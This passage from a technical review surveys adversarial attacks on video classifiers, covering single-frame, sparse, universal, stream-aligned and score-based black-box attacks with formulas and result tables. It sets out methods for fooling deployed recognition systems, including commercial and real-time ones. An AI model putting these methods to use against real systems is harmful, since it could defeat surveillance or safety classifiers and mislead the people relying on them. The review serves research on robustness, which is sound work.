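| Noise, first frame | 10.12% |
| Displacement, first frame | 29.99% |
| Displacement and noise, first frame | 47.57% |
| Displacement and noise, frame chosen by search | 99.89% |

The first row shows the 2018 attack. Displacement helped a lot, and the search helped even more. There is no row for noise with a chosen frame, so the comparison can't show how well the older attack would have done with a frame search.

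Choosing which frame to attack made little difference against a convolutional network followed by an LSTM. It raised the fooling rate from 56.22% to 57.22%, compared with 52.77% for the 2018 attack. Mu and colleagues found that the search usually picked early frames for this network, so always attacking the first frame was almost as effective. This fits the account of propagation above. The position of the best frame varied for I3D and for Inception-v3, an image network without a recurrent layer.

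The 99.89% figure limits the number of steps but not the distortion. In a separate experiment on I3D, Mu and colleagues set a minimum SSIM and allowed up to 500 steps:

| Minimum SSIM | Noise, first frame | Displacement and noise, first frame | Displacement and noise, chosen frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 8.06% | 16.56% | 35.44% |
| 0.96 | 10.1% | 51.9% | 96.20% |
| 0.94 | 12.9% | 66.2% | 97.46% |

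Tightening the limit from 0.96 to 0.98 lowered the full attack's success rate by more than 60 percentage points. Changing a single frame fools I3D almost every time if the change is allowed to be large enough, and the claim of imperceptibility depends on whether people can see a change of that size.

As with MAP, it is unclear whether SSIM is averaged over the whole video. The appendix defines the score as such an average, while the main text describes a sum of the losses in each frame. In an average over 40 frames, the 39 clean ones would contribute 0.975 on their own, so a minimum of 0.96 would hardly restrict the altered frame. But relaxing the minimum from 0.96 to 0.94 raised the fooling rate of the first-frame attack from 51.9% to 66.2%, so the limit was evidently restricting the attack. The scores most likely describe only the altered frame, which makes the limit stricter than the appendix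 suggests.

The choice of measure also affects which attack performs better. With a limit on the l2,1 norm instead of SSIM, the 2018 attack reached about 41% on I3D, four times its rate in the first experiment, and DeepSAVA reached 88.61%. Against the LSTM network, under the tighter of two l2,1 limits, the 2018 attack did slightly better than DeepSAVA, with 55.71% compared with 50%.

Mu and colleagues took their visibility thresholds from research on still images. The SSIM limit follows a study of attacks on image classifiers that used 0.95, and the norm limit follows a paper on image super-resolution. They describe the altered frames as "a little bit shaky but not obvious", point to demonstration videos, and argue that a frame on screen for 0.047 seconds is harder to notice than a still picture, but they did not test visibility on viewers. SSIM also compares each altered frame only with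 its original, so it can't detect a jolt between neighbouring frames, which is what a viewer could notice.

Displacement did have one practical advantage. Mu and colleagues found that it tended to survive video compression and decompression, whereas noise may stop working.

### Changing one pixel in a hundred

An attack can also be sparse within frames. Li and Wang, in *Universal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models*, looked for a single perturbation that would work on many videos while changing very few pixels. On UCF-101 and HMDB-51, changing 1% of the pixels reduced the recognition rate of a 3D-ResNet, a 3D convolutional network, to 5% or less. In a 16-frame clip of 112 by 112 pixels, 1% is about 2,000 pixels, or 125 per frame if evenly spread. They also derived two other attacks by changing how they selected the pixels. One places a patch on some frames, and the other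 uses a single pixel.

Li and Wang describe dense attacks on images as making small, imperceptible changes and sparse attacks as making larger, perceptible ones. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks via Superpixel-Based Jacobian Computation* (2022), which presents a white-box attack that selects both key frames and key pixels, instead assumes that sparse perturbations guarantee concealment. Counting the altered pixels isn't enough to determine which view is right, because it doesn't measure how much each pixel changes.

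The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values in a clip. Penalising it discourages scattered small changes to pixels, much as penalising the l2,1 norm does for frames. *Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition* (2022) reports that adding an l1 penalty made perturbations sparser but less effective against models other than the one used to compute them. However, the paper measures sparsity by the l1 norm, which reflects the total size of the changes, so a perturbation with a low l1 norm can still change every pixel.

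## Why some frames are more vulnerable than others

In a recurrent network, the early frames are usually the best ones to attack because the network's memory carries the change forward. A 3D convolutional network has no such memory, but *Just One Moment* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found that in two widely used networks of this kind, a frame's vulnerability still depends heavily on its position in the clip. The frame that shows the action most clearly is therefore not necessarily the most vulnerable. Changing frame 7 fools I3D far more often than changing frame 8, although neighbouring frames look nearly the same.

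*Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Neupane and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier attack that used a cruder version of this effect against Google's Cloud Video Intelligence service. At the time, the service based its labels on the first frame of every second, so changing that frame was enough to fool it, whatever the rest of the video showed.

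### Testing every position

Hwang, Kim and colleagues used 4,000 videos from Kinetics-400, ten from each class, to attack I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN, three pretrained networks that accept 32-frame clips. The last, an interaction-reduced channel-separated network, is a deeper 3D network that splits its filters into simpler parts to save computation. For each video, the researchers altered only frame 1, then only frame 2, and so on up to frame 32. They used the iterative gradient-sign attack with 30 steps and capped the change to each pixel value at ε = 2, 4, 8 or 16.

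In I3D, the fooling rate peaked at every fourth frame from frame 3 to frame 31. In SlowFast, it peaked at every fourth frame from frame 1 to frame 29. The peaks were at the same positions for every value of ε. In ir-CSN, all positions were fairly vulnerable, with somewhat higher rates near the two ends of the clip.

Video content can't explain a peak at every fourth frame. Each rate is an average over thousands of videos of different activities, and there is no reason for archery, cooking and swimming all to be most recognisable at frames 3, 7 and 11. Content could still affect which of the eight vulnerable frames is best to attack in a particular video, since the averages don't show how this varies between videos.

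A follow-up experiment suggests that many videos have no single decisive frame, because most frames contain enough information on their own for a model to label the video correctly. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, replaced every frame of a video with copies of one frame, trying each frame in turn. They used 1,900 videos that all their models had labelled correctly. I3D still gave the correct label 69.1% of the time, and the other three models between 62.3% and 69.4%.

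An attacker can find the most vulnerable frame position without gradients. Hwang, Kim and colleagues added random noise of up to 64 grey levels to one frame at a time. The labels seldom changed, but a hundred clips were still enough to identify the weakest position. At one query per position in each clip, this takes about 3,200 queries, and an attacker would need to do it only once per model. Wei, Chen and colleagues typically needed about four times as many queries for an untargeted attack on a single video.

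### Where the pattern comes from

The pattern in I3D comes from its first two layers. The first is a convolution whose filters each cover five consecutive frames. It has a temporal stride of 2, meaning the filters move forward two frames at a time, so 32 frames produce 16 outputs. The second, a pooling layer, also has a temporal stride of 2 and keeps every second output, leaving eight outputs spaced four frames apart.

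The positions can be calculated by assuming that the convolution pads the clip with two blank frames at each end, as is usual for a filter of this length. The remaining outputs are then centred on frames 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29. The output centred on frame 5 covers frames 3 to 7, and the next covers frames 7 to 11.

Each filter covers five frames, and in the pretrained model the last one has the most weight on average. The average sizes of the weights are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the last frame has nearly 60% of the total. The last frames of the eight windows are 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23, 27 and 31, the same positions where the attack worked best. Frame 7 appears in two windows, with weights of 0.10 and 0.01, for a total of 0.11, while frame 8 appears in only one, with a weight of 0.01.

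Some of this imbalance would remain even if the weights were equal. Each window is five frames long but starts four frames after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share a frame. The shared frames are again 7, 11, 15 and so on, and with equal weights they would have about twice the influence of the frames between them. The unequal weights make the difference much larger, but they come from one trained model, and another I3D could have different weights. The calculation also does not explain why frame 31 was the most vulnerable of the eight.

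SlowFast's peaks have a simpler explanation. Its fast branch receives all 32 frames, while its slow branch receives only every fourth one. The eight frames that enter both branches (1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29) again match the peaks exactly. The fast branch resembles I3D but has a temporal stride of 1, so it doesn't add a four-frame pattern of its own.

The first layers of ir-CSN also have a temporal stride of 1 and treat the frames evenly. Hwang, Kim and colleagues suggest that fooling rates are higher near the ends of the clip because the blank frames used as padding make a perturbation there stand out. Although ir-CSN treats frames evenly, changing its least vulnerable frame with ε = 16 fooled it on 75.4% of videos.

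This account predicts the right eight of 32 positions in two networks, which would be very unlikely if the account were wrong. The researchers did not run a direct test, which would be to change the stride, or feed different frames to the slow branch, and check whether the peaks moved.

Position also complicates attacks that rank frames separately for each video. *TenAd* describes the usual black-box method, which removes one frame at a time and ranks the frames by how much the classifier's output changes. The ranking is supposed to identify the frames with the most important content, but in a network like I3D it may partly reflect which positions have large weights. The same applies to ranking frames by their gradients, as Inkawhich and colleagues did in 2018. Later attacks that train an agent to choose frames could also learn to favor certain positions largely regardless of the video, and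 this could go unnoticed.

Frame 1 is not among the vulnerable positions in the I3D model that Hwang, Kim and colleagues tested. This may also help explain why Mu and colleagues did so much better on I3D when they searched for the best frame than when they always changed the first. If several positions were almost equally vulnerable, a search would also find different best frames in different videos. This remains a guess, because Mu and colleagues used 40-frame clips and did not report a periodic pattern.

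### How often one frame is enough

Hwang and colleagues found the weakest frame position in each network and attacked only that frame, which was 31 in I3D, 29 in SlowFast and 1 in ir-CSN. They called this the one frame attack and compared it with Wei, Zhu and Su's 2018 l2,1 attack.

| Network | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | l2,1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 81% |
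| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% | 72% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% | 68% |

Changing one frame in 32 by at most two grey levels fooled I3D on 83% of videos. The follow-up by Hwang, Zhang and colleagues also tested X3D, a smaller 3D network that takes 16 frames. X3D labelled only 1.7% of the videos correctly after a one-frame attack.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues attribute the l2,1 attack's lower rates to its reliance on recurrent memory, which none of these three networks has. This is plausible, but the table doesn't test it cleanly. The l2,1 attack has no per-pixel limit, so the attacks weren't matched for perturbation size. At ε = 2, the two attacks performed almost equally well on I3D and SlowFast, and the l2,1 attack did better on ir-CSN.

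The l2,1 result also depends strongly on the setup. The attack's fooling rate on I3D was 81% here, but about 10% when Mu and colleagues restricted it to the first frame. The two groups used different datasets and clip lengths, and probably altered different numbers of frames. I trust the comparison between frame positions more than the one between attacks, because only the position changed between trials.

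### One frame for many videos

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for every video. To find a universal one, Hwang and colleagues averaged the gradients over *K* videos before taking the sign:

$$G = \sum_{t \in P} \left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial J(x_k, y_k)}{\partial x_k^{(t)}} \right)$$

Here *x*ₖ is video *k*, *x*ₖ⁽ᵗ⁾ is its frame *t*, *y*ₖ is its correct label, and *P* is the set of positions used in the computation. The set can contain just the weakest position or all eight vulnerable ones.

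A perturbation computed from 1,500 training videos, using only the weakest frame position, fooled each of the three networks on more than 80% of 1,000 new videos at ε = 32. Using all the vulnerable positions worked better and needed fewer videos. For I3D and SlowFast, 500 training videos were enough for a fooling rate above 90% when the researchers applied this perturbation to the weakest frame. A perturbation computed for the weakest frame also worked well at the other vulnerable positions, but less well at the positions between them.

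The universal attack's perturbations are much larger than those in the table. The researchers used limits of 32, 48 and 64 grey levels, and even the smallest is twice the largest limit in their viewing test. Their finding that people rarely noticed one altered frame in a playing video therefore doesn't extend to this attack.

### When the attacker does not know where a clip begins

To attack a particular position in a clip, the attacker must know which frame of the video will become frame 1 of the clip. With a live stream, the attacker usually can't know this, because the classifier takes clips from a sliding window that may have started at any frame.

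Knowing the start would not be enough either, because clips often overlap. If a system takes a 16-frame clip every eight frames, frame 12 of one clip becomes frame 4 of the next. A perturbation on that frame has to work at both positions.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on C3D, using 16-frame clips from the UCF-101 test videos. They computed perturbations for all 16 ways of aligning a clip with the same stretch of video, then compared the perturbations that a given frame received at different positions. When a frame moved from position 5 to position 9, the correlation between its two perturbations averaged only 0.39. The attack also succeeded less often when the perturbation and the clip were misaligned. C3D's first layers have a temporal stride of 1, so a perturbation can depend on its position even in a network that processes incoming frames evenly.

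The attacker knows the model and can alter the stream before it reaches the classifier, but has no time to compute a new perturbation for each clip. The perturbation therefore has to be universal, meaning that the same one is used on every clip. An ordinary universal perturbation fails here because the classifier's input window can start partway through it. The clip then receives the end of one copy followed by the beginning of the next, a sequence the attacker never optimised.

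Li and colleagues solved this by training a generator network to produce perturbations that work in any rotation. If the 16 perturbation frames are numbered 1 to 16, the sequence 9 to 16 followed by 1 to 8 has to fool the classifier as well. They also wanted the attack to affect only one chosen activity, since a camera that suddenly mislabelled everything would arouse suspicion. Write *E*⁽ᵒ⁾ for the perturbation rotated by *o* frames and *p*ᵧ for the classifier's probability for the correct label. The generator minimises

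$$\sum_{o}\Bigl\{\lambda \sum_{x \in T} -\log\bigl[1-p_y(x+E^{(o)})\bigr] + \sum_{x \in S} -\log p_y(x+E^{(o)})\Bigr\}$$

The first inner sum covers clips of the chosen activity, *T*, and falls as the classifier becomes less confident in their correct label. The second covers clips of all other activities, *S*, and falls as the classifier becomes more confident in their correct labels. The constant λ balances the two aims. No pixel value can change by more than 10 grey levels.

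The table gives averages over all alignments. In each cell, the first figure is the share of clips of the chosen activity that C3D misclassified, and the second is the share of other clips that it still labelled correctly. Jester is a dataset of 27 hand gestures.

| Chosen activity | Fixed sequence | Sequence that works in any rotation | Same perturbation on every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick (UCF-101) | 68.26% / 84.19% | 84% / 87.52% | 87.58% / 83.37% |
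| Sliding a hand right (Jester) | 52.42% / 82.36% | 85.14% / 81.03% | 84.64% / 80.04% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the two figures for the rotating attack on UCF-101 appear in the opposite order, which makes little difference to the comparison.)

Training for every rotation largely solved the alignment problem, but repeating one perturbation on every frame, which leaves no sequence to disrupt, worked about as well for these two activities. It was less effective for the "shaking hand" gesture, fooling C3D on 70.92% of clips, compared with 79.03% for the rotating sequence. Only 54.83% of clips of other gestures kept their correct labels. Li and colleagues attribute this to motion, which matters more for recognising gestures than for most activities in UCF-101.

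All of these attacks alter every frame of the stream. Hwang and colleagues used the four-frame pattern to attack I3D and SlowFast more sparsely. They applied a universal perturbation at the same four positions in every 32 frames, choosing positions that leave different remainders when divided by 4. For example, positions 1, 10, 19 and 24 leave remainders of 1, 2, 3 and 0.

Suppose a clip begins at frame 6 of the stream. The perturbed frames 10, 19, 24 and 33 then occupy positions 5, 14, 19 and 28 in the clip. Position 19 is vulnerable in I3D, and position 5 is vulnerable in SlowFast. Starting the clip one frame later moves every perturbed frame back one position, but the four positions still leave different remainders when divided by 4, so one of the frames always falls on a vulnerable position.

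With 1,000 training videos, the fooling rate exceeded 70% for both networks at every perturbation limit tested. This is lower than the rate for a clip with a known starting point, which was above 90%. One likely reason is that the perturbation often falls on one of the less vulnerable of the eight positions. Training is simpler than in the attack by Li and colleagues because the optimisation doesn't have to cover every possible offset, as it does in a different time-invariant attack that makes the colours of the whole video flicker.

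The attacker still needs to know how the classifier samples the stream. If the classifier takes every second frame, a clip that begins at frame 1 places the altered frames at positions 1, 10, 17 and 26, and none of these is vulnerable in I3D. The researchers did not test the method on ir-CSN, which has no periodic pattern to exploit.

### Adding frames at the end

An attacker can also add new frames to a clip and perturb those. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* (2019), Chen, Xie and colleagues left the original frames unchanged and added black frames with text such as "thanks for watching" to the end of a clip. In their printed example, the added frames did not change the label until they perturbed them.

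They extended 24-frame clips to 28 frames and compared this attack with universal perturbations of the original frames. These were the fooling rates:

| Network | UCF-101, original frames | UCF-101, added frames | HMDB-51, original frames | HMDB-51, added frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D-ResNet | 95.4% | 98.1% | 93.0% | 97.8% |
| I3D-Inception | 2.6% | 69.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| CNN and LSTM | 18.1% | 47.1% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
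| C3D | 97.9% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| ResNet3D | 45.2% | 96.6% | 58.6% | 94.1% |
| P3D | 20.7% | 98.4% | 46.9% | 97.4% |

Adding frames greatly improved the attack against some networks but barely helped against others. Chen and colleagues suggest that adding the same frame to every video makes the videos more alike to the classifier, so the changes needed to fool it on different videos are less likely to cancel out. They illustrate this with a diagram but don't measure it. The perturbations were also usually larger on the added frames, which may explain part of the improvement.

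The LSTM network's result on UCF-101 is the lowest in its column, as one would expect if a change at the end of a clip has no later frames to affect. But with a separate perturbation for each video, the attack on added frames fooled this network every time, so the end of a clip is not safe even in a recurrent network.

The method doesn't solve the unknown clip boundary problem. In these experiments, the classifier's input always included the added frames. In a system that samples clips throughout a long video, they would appear only in the last few clips, if at all.

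### Transformers and other recent models

As of December 2026, no published test appears to attack each frame position of a video transformer in turn. The October 2026 benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues covers 30 classifiers, many of them transformers, but none of its 14 attacks is a single-frame test. Whether transformers have vulnerable positions like those in I3D is an open question.

The input layer of ViViT can merge patches from several consecutive frames into one vector, which resembles a convolution with a temporal stride. *ViViT* (2021) describes one initialisation that gives all the weight to the central frame of each group and none to the others. If some of that imbalance survived training, one frame in each group would be more vulnerable than its neighbours. The ViViT model in *Video-Based Sexual Harassment Detection Using Fine-Tuned Video Transformers* (2026) takes 32 frames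 in groups of two, so the pattern would repeat every two frames.

TimeSformer, which the same study configures with eight frames, cuts each frame into patches separately, so there is no reason to expect a periodic pattern from its input layer. However, the model also learns a separate set of values for each position, and these could make some frames more influential. The random-noise test would take little compute and could be used to check both models.

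Sparse attacks can work on transformers. *SVASTIN* (2024) reports a 100% fooling rate for a targeted sparse attack on MViT, counting an attack as successful only if the model gave the chosen wrong label a probability above 90%. This result measures the attack's strength and could occur whether or not some positions are especially weak. Some newer work no longer focuses on single frames. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025), for example, attacks large pretrained video models by disrupting the similarity between neighbouring frames across the whole clip.

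Many models that answer questions about videos process only a sample of the frames, so a perturbation on a skipped frame has no effect. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) notes that some models sample at regular intervals, while others look for scene changes or use a learned measure of importance. With regular sampling, a frame's position alone determines whether it is skipped, much as it did in Google's early service, but with the other two methods the video's content also affects the selection.

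Position also affects these models when nobody is attacking them. *Video-LevelGauge* (2025) tested how well they understand the same short segment at different points in a longer video. It found a bias towards some positions, which largely persisted when the number of frames sampled from the segment changed. An attacker might be able to exploit this bias, but the study did not test attacks.

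## Estimating gradients from a model's scores

An attacker who sees only a model's scores can still estimate its gradient by altering the clip slightly and measuring how the scores change. Even very rough estimates are enough to fool a classifier. Three attacks published between 2019 and 2021 (V-BAD, the motion-excited sampler and GEO-TRAP) reduced the number of queries this takes by restricting the noise patterns they tested. None of them is designed to change fewer frames.

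### Natural evolution strategies

The most common estimator in these attacks is natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used against image classifiers. The attacker draws a random direction *u*, which has one random number for each value in the clip. The attacker then queries the model twice, once after moving the clip a small distance σ along *u* and once after moving it the same distance the opposite way. The difference between the two scores becomes the weight for that direction, and the estimate is an average over *n* such pairs:

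$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[p(x+\sigma u_i)-p(x-\sigma u_i)\bigr]\,u_i$$

Here *p* is the model's probability for the correct label. Suppose a clip has only two values and *p* is 0.80. Raising the first value by 1 adds 0.02 to *p*, and raising the second by 1 subtracts 0.01. The true gradient is therefore (0.02, −0.01), but the attacker doesn't know this. With σ = 1, two pairs of queries might give:

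| Direction *u* | *p*(*x* + *u*) | *p*(*x* − *u*) | Difference | Difference × *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.02 | (0.02, 0.02) |
| (−1, 2) | 0.76 | 0.84 | −0.08 | (0.08, −0.16) |

The first pair alone gives an estimate of (0.01, 0.01), which has the wrong sign for the second value. Summing the last column and dividing by 4 gives (0.025, −0.035). The sizes are still wrong, but both signs are right, and the gradient-sign step uses only the signs. To lower *p*, the attacker lowers the first value and raises the second.

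Querying opposite directions in pairs helps because the starting score of 0.80 cancels out. With single queries, every direction would get a weight of about 0.80 whether it raised or lowered the score, so the useful differences would be hard to detect.

Ilyas and colleagues used the estimate in projected gradient descent. Their targeted attacks on an image classifier succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the classifier returned only its top label and that label's probability, the median rose to 49,624. The attacker then sees the target label's score only when that label ranks first, so the attack starts from an image of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original image, keeping the target label on top.

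Queries can also cost money. One commercial image classifier charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions at the time, so a million queries would have cost about $2,400.

Random search is an alternative to estimating gradients. It tries a random change and keeps it if the score moves the right way. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) lists both methods.

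### Why larger clips need more queries

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so each pair of queries reveals very little. Cosine similarity measures the quality of an estimate: it is 1 if the estimate points the same way as the true gradient and 0 if the two are perpendicular. For *n* pairs and a clip with *d* values, it is typically about

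$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d}}$$

For the 602,112-value clip, 24 pairs give a similarity of about 0.006. Reaching even 0.1 would take about 12,000 queries for a single step, and a clip with twice as many values would need twice the queries.

An attacker can instead take many small steps with poor estimates, but the total number of queries still grows with *d*. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) showed that estimating gradients from pairs of function values slows convergence by a factor of up to √*d*. The error in such methods typically falls with the square root of the number of steps, so reaching the same error can take *d* times as many steps. Sampling more directions per step reduces the number of steps in proportion, which leaves the total number of queries about the same (*Zeroth-order parallel sampling*, 2026). These results are for convex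 (bowl-shaped) functions, so they are only a guide for neural networks.

*Prior Convictions* (2018) proved that a standard way of estimating the gradient is optimal in a certain sense. To do better, an attacker needs some advance knowledge of the gradient.

Searching a smaller space helps only if the patterns that define it match the gradient better than random ones would. If an attacker picks 2,000 random patterns and estimates only how much of each to use, the estimate is more accurate within those patterns, but they contain only a small part of the gradient, and the two effects cancel.

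### V-BAD: starting from image models

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, took their patterns from image classifiers, because a perturbation that misleads one network often has some effect on another. Each step of their attack, V-BAD, has four parts:

1. Three image networks process each frame separately. The attack computes how to change the pixels so that the networks' internal features move towards random noise or, in a targeted attack, towards those of a video from the target class. It keeps only the direction of each change, up or down.
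2. The attack divides each frame into an 8 by 8 grid, which gives 2,048 patches for a 32-frame clip.
3. NES estimates one weight per patch, using 48 queries to the video model.
4. The attack multiplies each patch by its weight and takes a gradient-sign step.

Because the last step uses only signs, the queries decide whether to apply the image networks' pattern or its reverse in each patch.

The uncorrected patterns pointed very slightly away from the true gradient, with a cosine similarity of −0.0003. Jiang and colleagues suggested that image and video models might differ greatly, but noted that the patterns were still a good starting point. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) points out that an attacker can reverse a pattern that points the wrong way. V-BAD can do this separately for each patch, which may explain why the patterns were still useful.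 Many patches could match the gradient well, in one direction or the other, even though the overall similarity was near zero.

After correction, the similarity was 0.0047. Estimating every pixel separately took twice as many queries per step and gave 0.0030. The formula above predicts 0.0032 for that case, assuming frames of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for I3D. Jiang and colleagues concluded that an attack doesn't need an accurate gradient.

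They also tested the parts of the method on videos from 20 UCF-101 classes. With patterns from the image networks, the attack succeeded on every video and took 49,797 queries on average. With random patterns in the same patches, it succeeded on 95% and took 107,499 queries. Moving every value in a patch the same way, without image networks, succeeded on only 70% and took 51,786 queries. These averages exclude failed attacks, which makes the last method look more efficient than it was.

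In the main experiments, V-BAD could change each value by up to 5% of its range, or about 13 grey levels. Untargeted attacks fooled both networks on every test video. On UCF-101, they took an average of 3,642 queries for I3D, compared with 11,571 for attacks that estimated the gradient for every pixel separately. The average fell much further, from 12,628 to 784, for a network that combined a convolutional network with an LSTM. That network processes frames with an image network similar to those that supplied the patterns, which probably made the patterns more useful. Targeted attacks averaged between 34,260 and 84,294 queries across the datasets and networks.

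### The motion-excited sampler

V-BAD computes its patterns for each frame separately, without using the motion between frames. *Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) instead uses that motion to shape the random noise.

The sampler needs a motion map, which gives each pixel's horizontal and vertical movement. The map can come from optical flow or from compressed video files, which already store the movement of blocks of pixels. The sampler uses each pixel's movement as coordinates in an array of random noise and copies the number stored there. Every pixel in the frame with movement (4, 5) gets the noise value at position (4, 5). A moving arm might therefore get one value throughout and the still background another.

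The attack has one motion map for every 12 frames and assigns these maps to frames at random, so a frame can receive a map from another part of the video. The noise therefore doesn't follow an object through the clip.

Following *Prior Convictions*, the attack also keeps a running estimate of the gradient and corrects it slightly after each pair of queries, instead of starting again at every step. This works because the clip, and therefore its gradient, usually changes little between steps. Each step takes three queries, two for the estimate and one to check whether the attack has succeeded.

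Zhang and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on one video from each UCF-101 class. They limited changes to 3% of the pixel range, or about 8 grey levels, and counted each failed attack as 60,000 queries.

| Attack | I3D: queries / fooling rate | TSN: queries / fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| NES on the whole clip | 23,531 / 69.2% | 41,328 / 34.7% |
| *Prior Convictions* method | 10,590 / 89.1% | 24,890 / 66.3% |
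| V-BAD | 8,819 / 97.0% | 17,638 / 91.1% |
| Motion-excited sampler | 4,748 / 98.0% | 5,353 / 99.0% |

To check that motion was responsible, they replaced the nonzero values in the motion map with random numbers or with a simple sequence. On a smaller set of UCF-101 videos, the average number of queries for I3D rose from 6,876 to 13,773 with random numbers and 11,471 with the sequence. They concluded that the movement pattern was the key factor. But both replacements also give neighbouring moving pixels different values, which breaks up the blocks of identical noise, and V-BAD's results suggest that such blocks can be useful without any motion information. A better control would keep blocks of the same size but put them in places that don't match the motion.

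The attack also used the gap between the model's two highest raw scores, whereas V-BAD needs only the top label and its probability. When Zhang and colleagues switched from raw scores to probabilities on the smaller set, the average number of queries for I3D rose from 6,876 to 13,217 and the fooling rate fell from 100% to 90%. Some of the sampler's advantage may therefore come from having more information about the model's output.

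### GEO-TRAP: moving and scaling one frame of noise

Li, Aich and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, argued that an effective perturbation need not follow the motion in the video. Their attack, GEO-TRAP, draws a single frame of random noise, plus a separate geometric transformation for each frame of the clip. In the standard version, each transformation has three numbers: a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and a change of scale.

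For *T* frames of height *H* and width *W*, with *C* colour channels and *D* numbers per transformation, each random direction now has

$$HWC + TD$$

numbers instead of *THWC*. For the 16-frame clip, that is 37,632 + 48 = 37,680 instead of 602,112. The attack applies the 16 transformations to the noise frame, queries the model with the resulting direction and its opposite, and updates a running estimate of the gradient.

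The restriction applies to each direction the attack tests, but not to the finished perturbation. Every step uses new noise and new transformations, and the running estimate combines them, so the finished perturbation can be much more complex than one moving pattern.

A smaller search space does not by itself explain the improvement. Li, Aich and colleagues measured the cosine similarity at the first step of targeted attacks on UCF-101 and found about 0.0026 for GEO-TRAP and 0.0015 for the motion-excited sampler. Independent noise in every frame gave less than 0.001, and so did repeating one noise frame throughout the clip, even though repetition makes the search space 16 times smaller.

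The table gives their results for untargeted attacks on UCF-101. The averages include failed attacks. The temporal pyramid network (TPN) combines features at several speeds. GEO-TRAP and the sampler could change each pixel value by up to 10 grey levels, while the sparse attack by Wei, Chen and colleagues had no such limit.

| Target | Sparse attack: queries / fooling rate | Motion-excited sampler | GEO-TRAP |
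|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 5,206 / 70.2% | 14,336 / 81.6% | 11,490 / 86.2% |
| SlowFast | 3,507 / 87.2% | 4,673 / 97.2% | 1,547 / 98.8% |
| TPN | 6,539 / 71.8% | 20,369 / 75.8% | 17,716 / 76.1% |
| I3D | 6,949 / 84.7% | 7,400 / 94.4% | 4,887 / 97.4% |

GEO-TRAP beat the sampler on both measures against every network. The sparse attack used the fewest queries against C3D and TPN, but it also failed more often. Li, Aich and colleagues found that its gradient estimate can become zero, after which it stops sending queries, so a failed attack can use few queries.

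They also compared types of transformation. In untargeted attacks on I3D with the Jester gestures, changing only the scale took 1,239 queries, shifting and scaling together took 1,599, and shifting alone took 3,943. They suggested that extra parameters enlarge the search unnecessarily. That explains why scaling alone took fewer queries than the combination, but not why shifting alone, which also uses fewer parameters, took more. Scaling the noise seems to matter more than keeping the number of parameters low.

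### Saving queries without changing fewer frames

GEO-TRAP can produce some sparsity by accident, because a transformation may shrink the noise or move it out of the frame. But in the most distorted frames, the final perturbation was not sparse. Li, Aich and colleagues measured these frames by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when a frame is closer to the original. When GEO-TRAP attacked C3D on Jester, the worst frame averaged 28.3 decibels. Changing every value by the maximum of 10 grey levels would give 28.1, so nearly all the values in those frames must have changed by close to that maximum.

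The sparse attack's worst frame had an average PSNR of 22.1 decibels, which corresponds to about twice as much error. Li, Aich and colleagues set no per-pixel limit on this attack because they considered sparse perturbations less perceptible, but PSNR can't establish whether viewers would notice them less.

Changing fewer frames doesn't guarantee fewer queries either. Wei, Wang and Yan later tested these methods under a common limit of 15,000 queries. In untargeted attacks on UCF-101, the sparse attack by Yan and colleagues used more queries than V-BAD, the motion-excited sampler or GEO-TRAP against all four networks tested. Wei, Wang and Yan's own attack, which learns to select both frames and regions, used the fewest.

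V-BAD also used fewer queries than the two newer methods against all four networks, although the newer papers had reported the opposite. Such conflicting results make it hard to rank the attacks. Li, Aich and colleagues had left out the attack by Yan and colleagues because they could not replicate its results. In 2026, Plinskiy and colleagues wrote that published results were still hard to reproduce because researchers use incompatible implementations.

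*TenAd*, a more recent method, shrinks the search without selecting frames. It treats the clip as an array with four axes (time, height, width and colour) and restricts the perturbation to low-rank patterns, which combine short lists of numbers along each axis. The simplest pattern multiplies one list per axis. For the 16-frame clip, that takes only 16 + 112 + 112 + 3 = 243 numbers, and the pattern can still change every frame.

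## Attacking with only the predicted label

When a model returns only its top label, NES and similar estimators fail because small changes to a video rarely alter the label. An attacker can instead start from a video that the model already labels wrongly and shrink the perturbation by moving the video towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. The attacker can measure the perturbation's size without the model, so label-only attacks query the model only to check that the label is still wrong.

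The fooling rate is less informative here because an attack that starts from a misclassified video and keeps it misclassified always succeeds, unless the size of the final perturbation is limited. It is more useful to compare how small the perturbation has become after a given number of queries.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

The predicted label changes somewhere on the straight line from the original clip to a clip of another class. The points where it changes, over all such lines, form the decision boundary. An early method, the Boundary Attack, took random steps along this boundary and kept those that brought it closer to the original. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes it as pioneering but extremely inefficient, because the search was blind.

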